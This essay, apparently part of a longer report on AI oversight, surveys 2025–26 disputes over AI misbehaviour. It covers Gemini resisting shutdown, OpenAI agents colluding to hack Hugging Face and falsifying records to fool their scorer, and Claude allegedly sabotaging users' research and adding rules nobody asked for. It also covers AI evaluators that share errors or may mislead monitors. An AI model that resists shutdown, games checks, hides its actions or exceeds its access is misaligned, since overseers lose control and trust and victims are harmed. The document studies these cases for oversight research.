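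The argument continued among readers of Google DeepMind's report. One of them said that the instruction to allow shutdown had not been very ambiguous. Someone who lets a stranger take their pen during a maths quiz, because the teacher told them to, does not first try to hide the pen. One of the researchers answered that an escape room was a better comparison. If a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game early, most players will assume that the announcement is part of the puzzle. Gemini's reasoning had raised this possibility in 33% of the runs in which it failed to comply, and in 89% of the failures that followed an advance warning. (The researchers used Gemini itself to classify the reasoning, and people checked a sample.)

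Another reader thought "ambiguity" was the wrong explanation. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so an agent may come to pursue it whatever its goal is, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. In this reader's view, the models had followed that logic, and explicit instructions had only outweighed it for now. One of the researchers replied by distinguishing a narrow version, in which a model resists because shutdown would interrupt its current task, from a general one, in which training leaves it with a lasting preference for staying on. The test showed at most the narrow version. The reader didn't think the difference mattered much, because a capable model could work out in each new task that staying on was useful.

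They then considered whether a general instruction to obey the user's intent would remove the behaviour. Both expected that it would not. The reader took this to mean that developers would have to forbid each bad tactic by name, while the researcher thought the model could not tell what the user intended in such a strange situation. The experiment would therefore not have settled their disagreement, because each could explain the result they both expected. Part of the disagreement was about whether plain instructions will still restrain models trained on much longer tasks, and researchers can test that part on later models.

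### The ape-language comparison

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) discusses the shutdown experiments as part of wider research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that people do not want it to have. The researchers, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, thought this research was repeating the mistakes of psychologists who tried to teach language to apes in the 1960s and 1970s.

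In early reports, a chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace named his own chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky and hoped that it would one day interpret for its wild relatives. He recorded every exchange between Nim and its trainers, and the recordings showed that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a repeated request for an orange, which Nim could have produced by signing more or less at random until the fruit arrived. After Terrace published, funders withdrew from the field.

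Summerfield and colleagues attribute the failure to excitement about an astonishing idea, researchers' strong reasons to want it to be true, anecdotes without controls, and the lack of any theory of what would count as language. They ask scheming researchers for proper control conditions, clearer hypotheses and more restraint with words that attribute a mind to the model. Fortune (2026) gives an example of such wording in its report on a University of California study of models that acted to keep other models running. The researchers thought this behaviour might reflect "something resembling AI solidarity".

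The shutdown dispute fits the comparison quite well. Google DeepMind's version, in which the notice arrived after the task, was the kind of control the ape researchers had lacked, and it favoured the more mundane explanation. The warning about researchers' incentives applies to both sides. In an appeal for donations, Palisade Research listed the press coverage of its shutdown results and a mention in Congress, while Google DeepMind was investigating a Google model.

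The same appeal conceded part of the criticism, acknowledging that most behavioural research produces existence proofs, which show that a model can behave in some way under some conditions but reveal little about when or why. The member of Palisade's team who had spoken with Nanda added that an existence proof means less if researchers searched through many prompts to get it, and that Palisade had found resistance on about its second attempt. This reasonably answers the charge of picking out a striking anecdote, though outsiders have to take the number of attempts on trust. An existence proof can also be enough for some purposes, since an operator who needs a reliable off switch learns something important from a single failure. Summerfield and colleagues would not object to this, as they think the risk is real and want better evidence about it for that reason.

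The ape controversy didn't end as cleanly as the comparison suggests. Washoe's trainers objected that drilling Nim had been a poor way to teach a chimpanzee. In tests published in 1993, Sue Savage-Rumbaugh's team gave a bonobo named Kanzi 660 spoken requests, with controls against cueing, and he responded correctly to about 72%. Few people now doubt that Kanzi understood many of the requests. Whether that amounts to language depends on whether the definition requires grammar in the animal's own signing, and further trials with Kanzi could not have settled the definition.

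Terrace's reversal is a problem for the strong form of the social-choice claim. Terrace had wanted the project to succeed and had staked a reputation on it, but gave it up because of what the recordings showed. But other researchers in the field did not concede, and the loss of funding did as much as the recordings to close the question.

### Whether evidence from inside a model could decide

Palisade and Google DeepMind both based their analyses on the model's behaviour and written reasoning. Examining its internal computation might seem a more direct way to find out what it was trying to do.

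Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They invented 52 biases for reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They taught a language model about all 52, rewarded it for exploiting some of them, and trained it not to reveal what it was doing. The model also began to exploit the others, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

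Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. Three had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data, and all three found the hidden aim. They used interpretability tools, probing conversations and searches through the data. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, and did not find the aim.

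Access clearly helped, but the experiment cannot show how much looking inside the model contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data. As in *AuditBench*, the organisers could score the teams only because they had planted the aim themselves, and nobody planted one in o3 or Grok 4. Palisade also could not have carried out such an audit, because outside researchers do not have those models' weights.

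A deeper problem is that the inside of a network may support more than one account of what it does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a very small network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR, a function that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One of several ways to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first is 1, then whether only the second is, and give 1 if either holds. The two methods always give the same output but go through different intermediate steps.

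The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possibility. They first took candidate methods and looked for places in the network that carried out each method's intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced an internal value with the one it would have had for a different input, then checked whether the output changed as the method predicted. Two incompatible methods passed this test perfectly, each in several different places. The researchers then worked in the other direction, looking for parts of the network that could do the whole job alone. They found many, and each had several consistent interpretations.

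This result covers only tiny networks and simple logic. Nobody can enumerate every explanation of a large language model, so it isn't known whether the problem is better or worse there. But the result does show that an explanation can pass the field's strictest tests and still have equally successful rivals. If one evaluator reported a circuit for "finish the task" and another reported a circuit for "stay switched on", and both circuits scored perfectly, the company could not tell from the scores which to believe.

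Méloux and colleagues question whether explanations need to be unique. On a practical view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or change the model's behaviour. The 2026 work on "task badness" moves towards that standard, since subtracting a moderate amount of the pattern made one model cheat less, whether or not "badness" is the only correct name for it. The 56 models of *AuditBench* gave researchers many more planted behaviours to practise on than the single model of 2025. Both make internal evidence more useful for prevention, but neither provides a way to choose between two motives that predict the same behaviour and respond to the same intervention. A charge of bad intent may depend on that choice.

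### Claude and the charge of sabotage

In November 2026 a similar public dispute began, this time over ordinary use. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, reports that the developer Pietro Schirano accused Anthropic's Claude models of trying to sabotage machine learning research "at every stage". Others joined him, including Jake Kozloski, the founder of a dating company, who said Claude had secretly added rules to ignore users' skin-tone preferences and had sabotaged a model for estimating IQ.

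Edwin Wee Arbus, a spokesperson for Anthropic, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work. Arbus said some of the reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude too rigidly follows rules it set itself during a long task, and that users could ask it to review and remove those rules. Arbus also said Anthropic had limited some of Claude Fable 5.2's AI research skills in training, so that it was about as capable in those areas as an earlier model.

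Many users were suspicious because of what had happened in June. The documentation for Claude Fable 5 had stated that some safeguards would reduce the model's effectiveness without the user seeing them, so nobody needed to infer Anthropic's intention. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company retreated after researchers accused it of "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

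The November evidence was much weaker. According to KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026), one developer compared a model that Claude had supervised for 24,000 training steps with one that Google's Gemini Neon had trained for only 4,000. The developer also had Gemini, a rival company's model, audit other projects, and it reported "active decisions" to slow down the tools. A single comparison cannot distinguish sabotage from bad engineering or from the limits that Anthropic had admitted to. A better test would give Claude many pairs of equally difficult tasks, one in AI research and one outside it, and record whether it did worse on the research tasks and hid the fact. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models sabotaging code in experimental scenarios, so the accusation was not absurd, but the report does not cover these users'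 projects.

Pearl suggests that June and November differ in intent, and that without a scheme there is only overcaution. This treats the company's intent and the model's behaviour as one question. In the log Kozloski published, the agent appears to agree to a policy, remove it, and then fail to mention the removal. If the log is accurate, Anthropic could be telling the truth about its training while Claude knowingly worked against its user. That would count as misalignment under the essay on model forensics, whatever the company had planned. But if Claude had lost track of the request after many hours of work, the same log would be a record of a mistake.

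No one had the authority to rule on the complaint. Anthropic held the training records and the model, and users held the logs of their own projects. Dissatisfied users could still leave and carry on in their own way. Schirano had already built a tool that sent Claude's work to competing models.

### What "resist" and "intend" have to mean

Suppose a contract lets a customer cancel if a model resists shutdown in more than 1% of tests. By Google DeepMind's count, Gemini exceeds that limit under the original instructions, exceeds it by less after a warning, and stays within it once shutdown has clear priority. By Palisade's count, it may also stay within the limit after the warning. The customer and the supplier could accept all these measurements and still disagree about whether the contract allows cancellation. More test runs would make the percentages more precise, but the parties would still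 have to agree on which instructions to use and whether a failed attempt to resist counts.

"Intend" is harder because a model can intend an act without intending any wrong. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that it must find a way to finish its task, then tried to prevent the shutdown, so it seems fair to say that the attempt was deliberate. But it may not have meant to defy anyone, particularly if it took the shutdown notice for part of a puzzle. Google DeepMind's verdict that the model intended no harm and a critic's verdict that it deliberately avoided shutdown can therefore both be correct.

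How to define resistance depends on the decision being made. An operator who may have to stop a model in an emergency should count every delay as resistance, since a delay does the same damage whatever caused it. A developer choosing between rewriting the instructions and retraining the model needs a narrower definition, because clearer instructions will help a confused model but may not change one that understood the original instructions and carried on.

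## Why pooling conflicting verdicts does not settle them

The company with the billing agent has three evaluators whose verdicts conflict. The easiest remedy is to let them vote, and some automated evaluations already do this. *ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes open-source software in which several AI "jurors" score the record of an agent's behaviour and may vote again if they disagree. How much a vote helps depends on whether the evaluators make different mistakes and whether they are all answering the same question.

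### What a majority adds

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the classic argument for voting in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them right. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as voters are added.

Suppose three independent evaluators are each right 70% of the time. All three are right in 34.3% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and exactly two are right in another 44.1% (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3). The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, and with nine such evaluators it would be right 90.1% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy if the evaluators are usually wrong. If three independent evaluators are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

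Evaluators with similar training who read the same log may not judge independently. Suppose three evaluators are each right 70% of the time. If they always judged independently, their majority would be right 78.4% of the time. If they instead share a single judgment in 60% of cases and judge independently in the rest, the majority's accuracy is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 78.4%, or 73.4%, so most of the benefit of voting is lost. Adding more evaluators of the same kind could never raise this above 82%, because they would still share a single judgment in 60% of cases, and that judgment would be wrong 30% of the time.

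Unanimous verdicts lose even more reliability. When three independent evaluators agree, they are right 92.7% of the time. With the shared judgments, three evaluators agree about twice as often, but when they do, they are right only 74.5% of the time.

### How often AI evaluators make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. (This 60% measures something different from the 60% in the example above.) On another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them on different designs.

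In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend across 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test.

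In May 2026, Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested a panel of nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. If the models had made errors at the same individual rates but independently, their majority vote would have been about 94% accurate. It was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best model alone.

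Kohli converts the overlap in errors into an effective number of votes with the formula k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/0.391, or about 2.6, so a much larger panel of similar models would add very little. Taking only one judge from each company did not help, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

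Some of those errors may have been reasonable minority readings of ambiguous sentences, since the "correct" label was a majority opinion. But Kohli also found about two effective votes on a task with fixed right answers. In October 2026, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reported a similar result for legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote.

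Voting can still be useful despite these results. Kohli notes that panels tend to beat their average member, and researchers can identify the best model only because they have an answer key. A company without one might sensibly use a panel to avoid relying on one bad evaluator. The billing company's evaluators also use very different methods, so their mistakes may overlap less than those of nine language models reading the same text. But the company could measure the overlap only with past cases in which it knew the truth.

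### When majorities contradict themselves

Voting can cause another problem when a verdict depends on more than one question, even if every evaluator is careful and independent. Suppose the company decides that an agent's behaviour is unacceptable if, and only if, the agent knew the act was forbidden and did it deliberately. The company asks its three evaluators both questions.

| | Did the agent know the act was forbidden? | Did it act deliberately? | Was its behaviour unacceptable? |
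|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluator B | Yes | No | No |
| Evaluator C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each evaluator's position is consistent. B might think the agent knew the rule against deleting tests but removed the file by accident with a clean-up command. C might think it meant to delete the file but had lost track of the rule. The majority, however, contradicts itself by affirming both conditions for unacceptable behaviour and then finding the behaviour acceptable.

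The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in courts where several judges decide a case together. In *Aggregating sets of judgments* (2002), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit showed that it can affect any group that judges connected questions, and called it the discursive dilemma. In one of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the purchase, yet each condition has a two-to-one majority in its favour.

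List and Pettit then proved that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. Their theorem covers groups of two or more people who judge two separate propositions, P and Q, as well as "P and Q" and its negation. It considers procedures for combining their judgments that meet three conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the procedure accepts every possible combination of judgments, provided that each person's own judgments are rational.
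- **Anonymity:** the result stays the same if people exchange their sets of judgments, so nobody's opinion has special weight.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on what the members think of that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition.

No procedure that meets these conditions can guarantee rational group judgments. "Rational" here means complete (the group accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted).

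The evaluators' answers prove this for a group of three. Let P be "the agent knew" and Q be "it acted deliberately". Two evaluators accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "not both P and Q". Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters can matter, so the group must accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", which contradicts its rejection of P.

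Many panels will never produce this pattern, but a company whose rule meets all three conditions cannot be sure of avoiding it. The company therefore has to give up one of the conditions or accept verdicts that are not fully rational.

### The cost of each way out

In a premise-based procedure, the evaluators vote on the two conditions and the company derives the verdict from the results. The verdict is then that the billing agent behaved unacceptably, even though two of the three evaluators think otherwise. In the employees' case, the same procedure would result in a purchase that all of them oppose.

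The company must also decide which questions count as premises. List (2009) points out in *The theory of judgment aggregation* that whoever sets the order of the questions can influence the result. Suppose the company first asks whether the agent knew, and the majority says yes. It then asks whether the behaviour was unacceptable, and the majority says no. To stay consistent, the company must conclude that the agent did not act deliberately, although two of the evaluators believe it did.

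Premise-based voting also rewards insincerity. If C wants the agent cleared, C can pretend to think the deletion was accidental. That reverses the majority on the second question, and the verdict becomes "acceptable". An evaluator who works for the agent's developer might have a reason to do this.

A conclusion-based procedure counts only the final verdicts, so it clears the agent by two votes to one, but the company has no agreed reason for the decision. If B is right, the company needs safeguards against accidental deletion, whereas if C is right, it needs better reminders of the rules. The company cannot tell from the vote which to build, and a customer who challenges the decision will find that the two evaluators who voted to clear the agent disagree about what happened.

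Even if the evaluators' errors are independent, the two procedures have different error rates. Suppose each evaluator answers each of the two questions correctly 70% of the time. If the agent knew and acted deliberately, the premise-based procedure condemns it 61% of the time and the conclusion-based procedure 49% of the time. If only one of the two conditions holds, the premise-based procedure wrongly condemns it 17% of the time and the conclusion-based procedure 11% of the time. The company can calculate these rates, but to choose between the procedures it must decide how much worse it is to keep a bad agent than to withdraw a good one.

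Another way out is to give one evaluator priority. That person's judgments are consistent, so the company's are too, but the other evaluators' findings no longer count. List describes a later theorem by Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees showing that if anonymity is dropped and the other requirements are kept, the only possible procedures are dictatorships, in which one fixed person always decides. A milder version, which also relaxes systematicity, lets the chosen person decide only when the majorities conflict, perhaps with a right of appeal. Either way, the company has to choose that person, as Congress had to find a fifteenth member for the commission that settled the 1876 presidential election by votes of 8 to 7.

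The company could instead require more than a simple majority. For three connected propositions like these, any threshold above two thirds prevents contradictions. A panel of three would then have to be unanimous, but the billing evaluators do not all agree on any of the propositions. They would return no verdict, and whether the agent kept running would depend on the default rule.

Finally, the evaluators could talk until their opinions no longer produce a conflict. List and Pettit show that majority voting avoids such conflicts if an odd number of people can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, all who accept it are on one side and all who reject it are on the other, because the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle. Discussion may bring a group closer to this arrangement but is not guaranteed to. It may also lead AI evaluators to agree on a mistake, as happened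 when Jiang and colleagues had models try to resolve their differences.

### How much of a score comes from the judge

Military wargames have long lacked a set of correct answers to check moves against, so an umpire decides whether each move succeeds. Umpires' methods range from following a rulebook to using free judgment. In *Thumb on the scale* (October 2026), Epstein applied these methods to AI judges. Epstein runs a wargaming consultancy and used one of its exercises, about what investigators could prove after AI agents had broken into a company's servers.

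The exercise had 378 scripted actions across nine games. For each action, a player stated the odds of success, an umpire set a target, and the roll of a 20-sided die decided the outcome. Epstein kept the rolls fixed and changed only the umpire. One version used a rulebook, another let an AI judge adjust the rulebook's target, a third let the judge set the target alone, and the fourth used a panel of four AI judges.

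Running the same judge a second time changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes when the judge could only adjust the rulebook's target, and 14% to 16% when it set the target on its own. Replacing a judge with another company's model changed only about three percentage points more of the outcomes than a repeat run did, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference.

Epstein also used two judges and two methods to break down the variation in the odds of success implied by the rulings. Differences between actions accounted for 34% of the variation, and differences between rulings on the same action accounted for the other 66%. Very little came from one judge (1.0%) or one method (0.2%) being more generous overall. Particular pairings of judge and method accounted for 5.6%. The remaining 59.2% followed no general pattern, and some of it arose because the judges ruled inconsistently from one run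 to the next.

An average can therefore look stable while individual verdicts change. The rulebook passed 271 actions and the panel passed 279, but the panel reversed 40 of the rulebook's verdicts, turning 24 failures into passes and 16 passes into failures. If each action had been a separate AI agent awaiting approval, the approval rate would have shown almost nothing about which agents the change of judge had helped or hurt.

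The method of combining the panel's opinions mattered too. Each judge gave two numbers, a difficulty and a bonus to add to the die roll. Epstein first took the median of each number separately, which sometimes paired a difficulty with a bonus that no judge had given. The revised method converted each judge's pair into odds of success and took the median of those. The two methods set different targets for 307 of the 378 actions, although both used the same four opinions for each action. The first method went wrong much as the vote on the billing agent did, by separating answers that made sense only together.

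Drawing on wargaming practice, Epstein recommends reporting disagreement among judges instead of averaging their verdicts. An evaluation should also state how much of the final score depends on the judge, how often the judge changes its own rulings, and how many rulings support each conclusion. In the exercise, a finding that depended on 190 rulings stayed the same through every change of umpire on the first run, while a finding that depended on 15 changed under four of the six AI umpires.

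The experiment only partly supports the advice about disagreement. Epstein expected the panel's rulings to be least stable where its members disagreed most, but found almost no relationship between the two. None of the judges ever reported being unsure. Because the exercise has no right answers, the results show how much the rulings changed but not which were better.

Disagreement may be more useful if evaluators report it question by question. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that a single pass or fail hides whether a model lacked the ability, misread an instruction or faced an ambiguous policy. Reynolds has evaluators record these judgments separately and treats a disagreement as a possible fault in the test or the scoring instructions. For the billing agent, this would show that B and C cleared it for different reasons. An engineer could then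 check whether the rule against deleting tests was still in the text the model was processing, and whether the deletion came from a broader clean-up command. The answers might change one evaluator's mind and remove the conflict.

### Choosing the rule

If the conflict remains, the same three sets of answers make the agent's behaviour unacceptable under a premise-based rule and acceptable under a conclusion-based rule, while a unanimity rule gives no verdict. No further test of the agent can show which rule to use. The company could vote on which rule to use, but it would need a rule for counting those votes.

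Choosing between the rules is easier before anyone knows the verdicts. Afterwards, B and C can see that counting conclusions will clear the agent and A that counting premises will condemn it, so each has a reason to favour the rule that produces their own answer. A company that chooses the rule in advance avoids this, and can weigh each rule's likely errors by the harm they would cause. It still has to settle who may choose the rule, and whether the developer, the customers and the evaluators will accept a result they think is wrong.

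## Outside investigators inside OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

The company with the billing agent can set its decision rule in advance, but if it also runs the inquiry, its customers have to take its word for the result. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each let outsiders examine private records and publish their conclusions. Most of these investigators came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. They learned a great deal that the public could not have, but they could not make either company change or withdraw a model.

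### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing hundreds of AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents made contact with one another, which OpenAI had not intended, and together hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt worked under contract to METR. The three published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. They had planned two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits, because their early drafts exposed gaps in the data.

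The two sides agreed on seven questions beforehand. The investigators would ask which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they collaborated. OpenAI added the seventh question, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

The evidence consisted of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit they received an overlapping set of 1,196, chosen because the agents had used the main message board. To check how complete this set was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in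 which an agent had written each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. On the same visit they discovered that a recurring term in the messages, which they had taken for a phase of the agents' project, was an agent's name.

About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible as set, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They believed the program would check how they had reached their answers. OpenAI had never put that check in place, so the agents could have passed with answers they already had.

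The investigators could establish less about why the agents behaved this way. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group, and they seemed generally inclined to help their "peers". One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had rewarded collaboration in some settings, which might explain this inclination. But the agreed terms of the inquiry excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, and OpenAI redacted some information about how it had trained the main model.

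The investigators also could not experiment on that model, because OpenAI had deactivated it, so they had to infer motives from what the agents had written at the time. Researchers who studied Kimi K2 Thinking's forbidden shortcut had been able to vary Kimi's situation and see whether its behaviour changed.

The estimated share of agents interested in concealment depended on how it was defined. Under a narrow definition, at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions. Earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to deceive the automated scorer and did not mention deceiving people. At least 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but could not rule out more skilful falsification. The agents therefore had some opportunity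 to alter the evidence about themselves.

### AI analysts as witnesses

The transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Even if each transcript were only one million tokens long, a person reading full time would need about 30 years to finish all 1,300. The investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, do most of the reading. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access, and by the last visit OpenAI had raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

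These AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, which METR's investigators could not check thoroughly either. In their report, they call the analysts "often-unreliable". One analyst missed a large amount of data when preparing a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

In a less obvious error, the AI analyst made one episode sound milder than it was. An agent had submitted a malicious change to one of Hugging Face's private projects, with a description that made it look harmless. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the episode, and it suggested that the first might have made it sound too worrying, because the agent had approval from "the board", which meant the other agents on the message board.

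The investigators saw no evidence that either analyst was lying. They thought GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. But about 5% of the agents in the attack had been running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. A second opinion from the same model offers little protection against this. Kohli's nine judges were worth only about two independent votes, and two copies of one model are likely to share even more mistakes. A model from another company might have been a better second reader, if OpenAI had been willing to let a competitor's system process its transcripts.

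The investigators believed that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but also that they could not have done the work in six days without AI help. Their count of how many agents wrote to the board is less vulnerable to such errors because it relies mostly on the message records. Their conclusion that the agents wanted to help their peers relies much more on passages that an AI system chose and summarised.

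Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by having AI search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts for outside investigators at METR, it discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained the fourth incident.

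Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. That is encouraging, but Anthropic was still relying on Claude to recognise misconduct by Claude, and finding four known cases does not show how many unfamiliar ones the search would miss.

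### OpenAI's own report and its response

OpenAI published its own report on the incident the same day as METR's, drawing partly on the outside inquiry. The three investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and their terms did not allow for checking its claims. The terms also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had gone, and whether the planned remedies were adequate, so METR's report gave readers no independent check on OpenAI's account of those subjects.

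OpenAI also set the dates the investigators could study, from 26 June to 13 July. In a talk at the Black Hat security conference, it had said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators could not study what happened before or after the set dates. They also could not consider whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, although evidence of one soon appeared. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) recount in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that by mid-September, details had emerged of other OpenAI agents communicating through an old wiki and attacking a software repository.

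Kapoor and Narayanan write that many AI safety researchers saw the Hugging Face attack as a crisis of alignment that would get worse as agents learned to reason covertly, while many cybersecurity practitioners thought a company had neglected basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground but regard the attack as primarily a security failure. They argue that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented it, and that companies should be liable for what their agents do.

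The inquiry could not decide between these readings because OpenAI's safeguards were outside its scope. A full audit of the safeguards would have helped but might not have ended the disagreement. Weak safeguards and an agent's willingness to get round them can both contribute to the same attack, and people who accept both causes may still emphasise different ones, depending on which they think a company can fix.

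OpenAI decided what to do with the model, and it acted before the inquiry reported. It told the investigators that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model and restricted researchers' access to it. The outside findings therefore cannot have caused the withdrawal. OpenAI apparently withdrew the model because of what it already knew about the incident, and no outside body ordered it to. The company gave up a capable research model after learning what the model had done, which is evidence against the strong form of the social-choice claim. The evidence is modest because keeping a model that had hacked another company would also have hurt OpenAI.

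Hugging Face could protect only itself, which it did by cutting off the agents' access on 13 July. On 30 September, METR's president told a US Senate subcommittee about the incident (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The senators could question witnesses and propose laws, but they could not use the hearing to rule on the model. METR could not compel OpenAI to answer further questions, though a statutory accident board of the kind some people have proposed might be able to.

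### Agreement on different grounds

METR's work on Anthropic mostly concerned harm that might happen. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed whether the company's models could contribute to a catastrophe through misalignment, automated research, or chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low". A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading it for the cybers* (2026), points out that the previous rating had been "very low". Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research as "low", but less confidently than before, because the models had become too good for its best tests to measure.

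The misalignment chapter bases its case on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about is expected to do little harm, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. Anthropic lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The chapter also includes Claude's review of the assessment, so one of the reviewers belonged to the model family being assessed.

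METR responded on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and thought its report fell far short of what it would take to rule out misalignment with confidence. They also doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have concluded.

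This resembles the vote on the billing agent, which two evaluators cleared for incompatible reasons. Anthropic and METR agreed on the rating for July's models, but their reasons have different implications for the next ones, which someone who read only that they agreed would miss. If a model is safe because it cannot do much damage, that reassurance disappears when a more capable model replaces it, whereas some of the reassurance may carry over if the model is safe because the safeguards work.

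METR (2026) had taken a similar position in May, when it reviewed the chapter on automated research in Anthropic's February report, which had rated the risk of catastrophe "very low". METR agreed with that rating but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative answer. It also objected that AI might speed up research substantially, and so add to the danger, well before automating it fully.

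METR accepted the rating because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report and wrote a second version of its review to cover the changes. Anthropic could therefore use the criticism to improve its argument without changing its conclusion.

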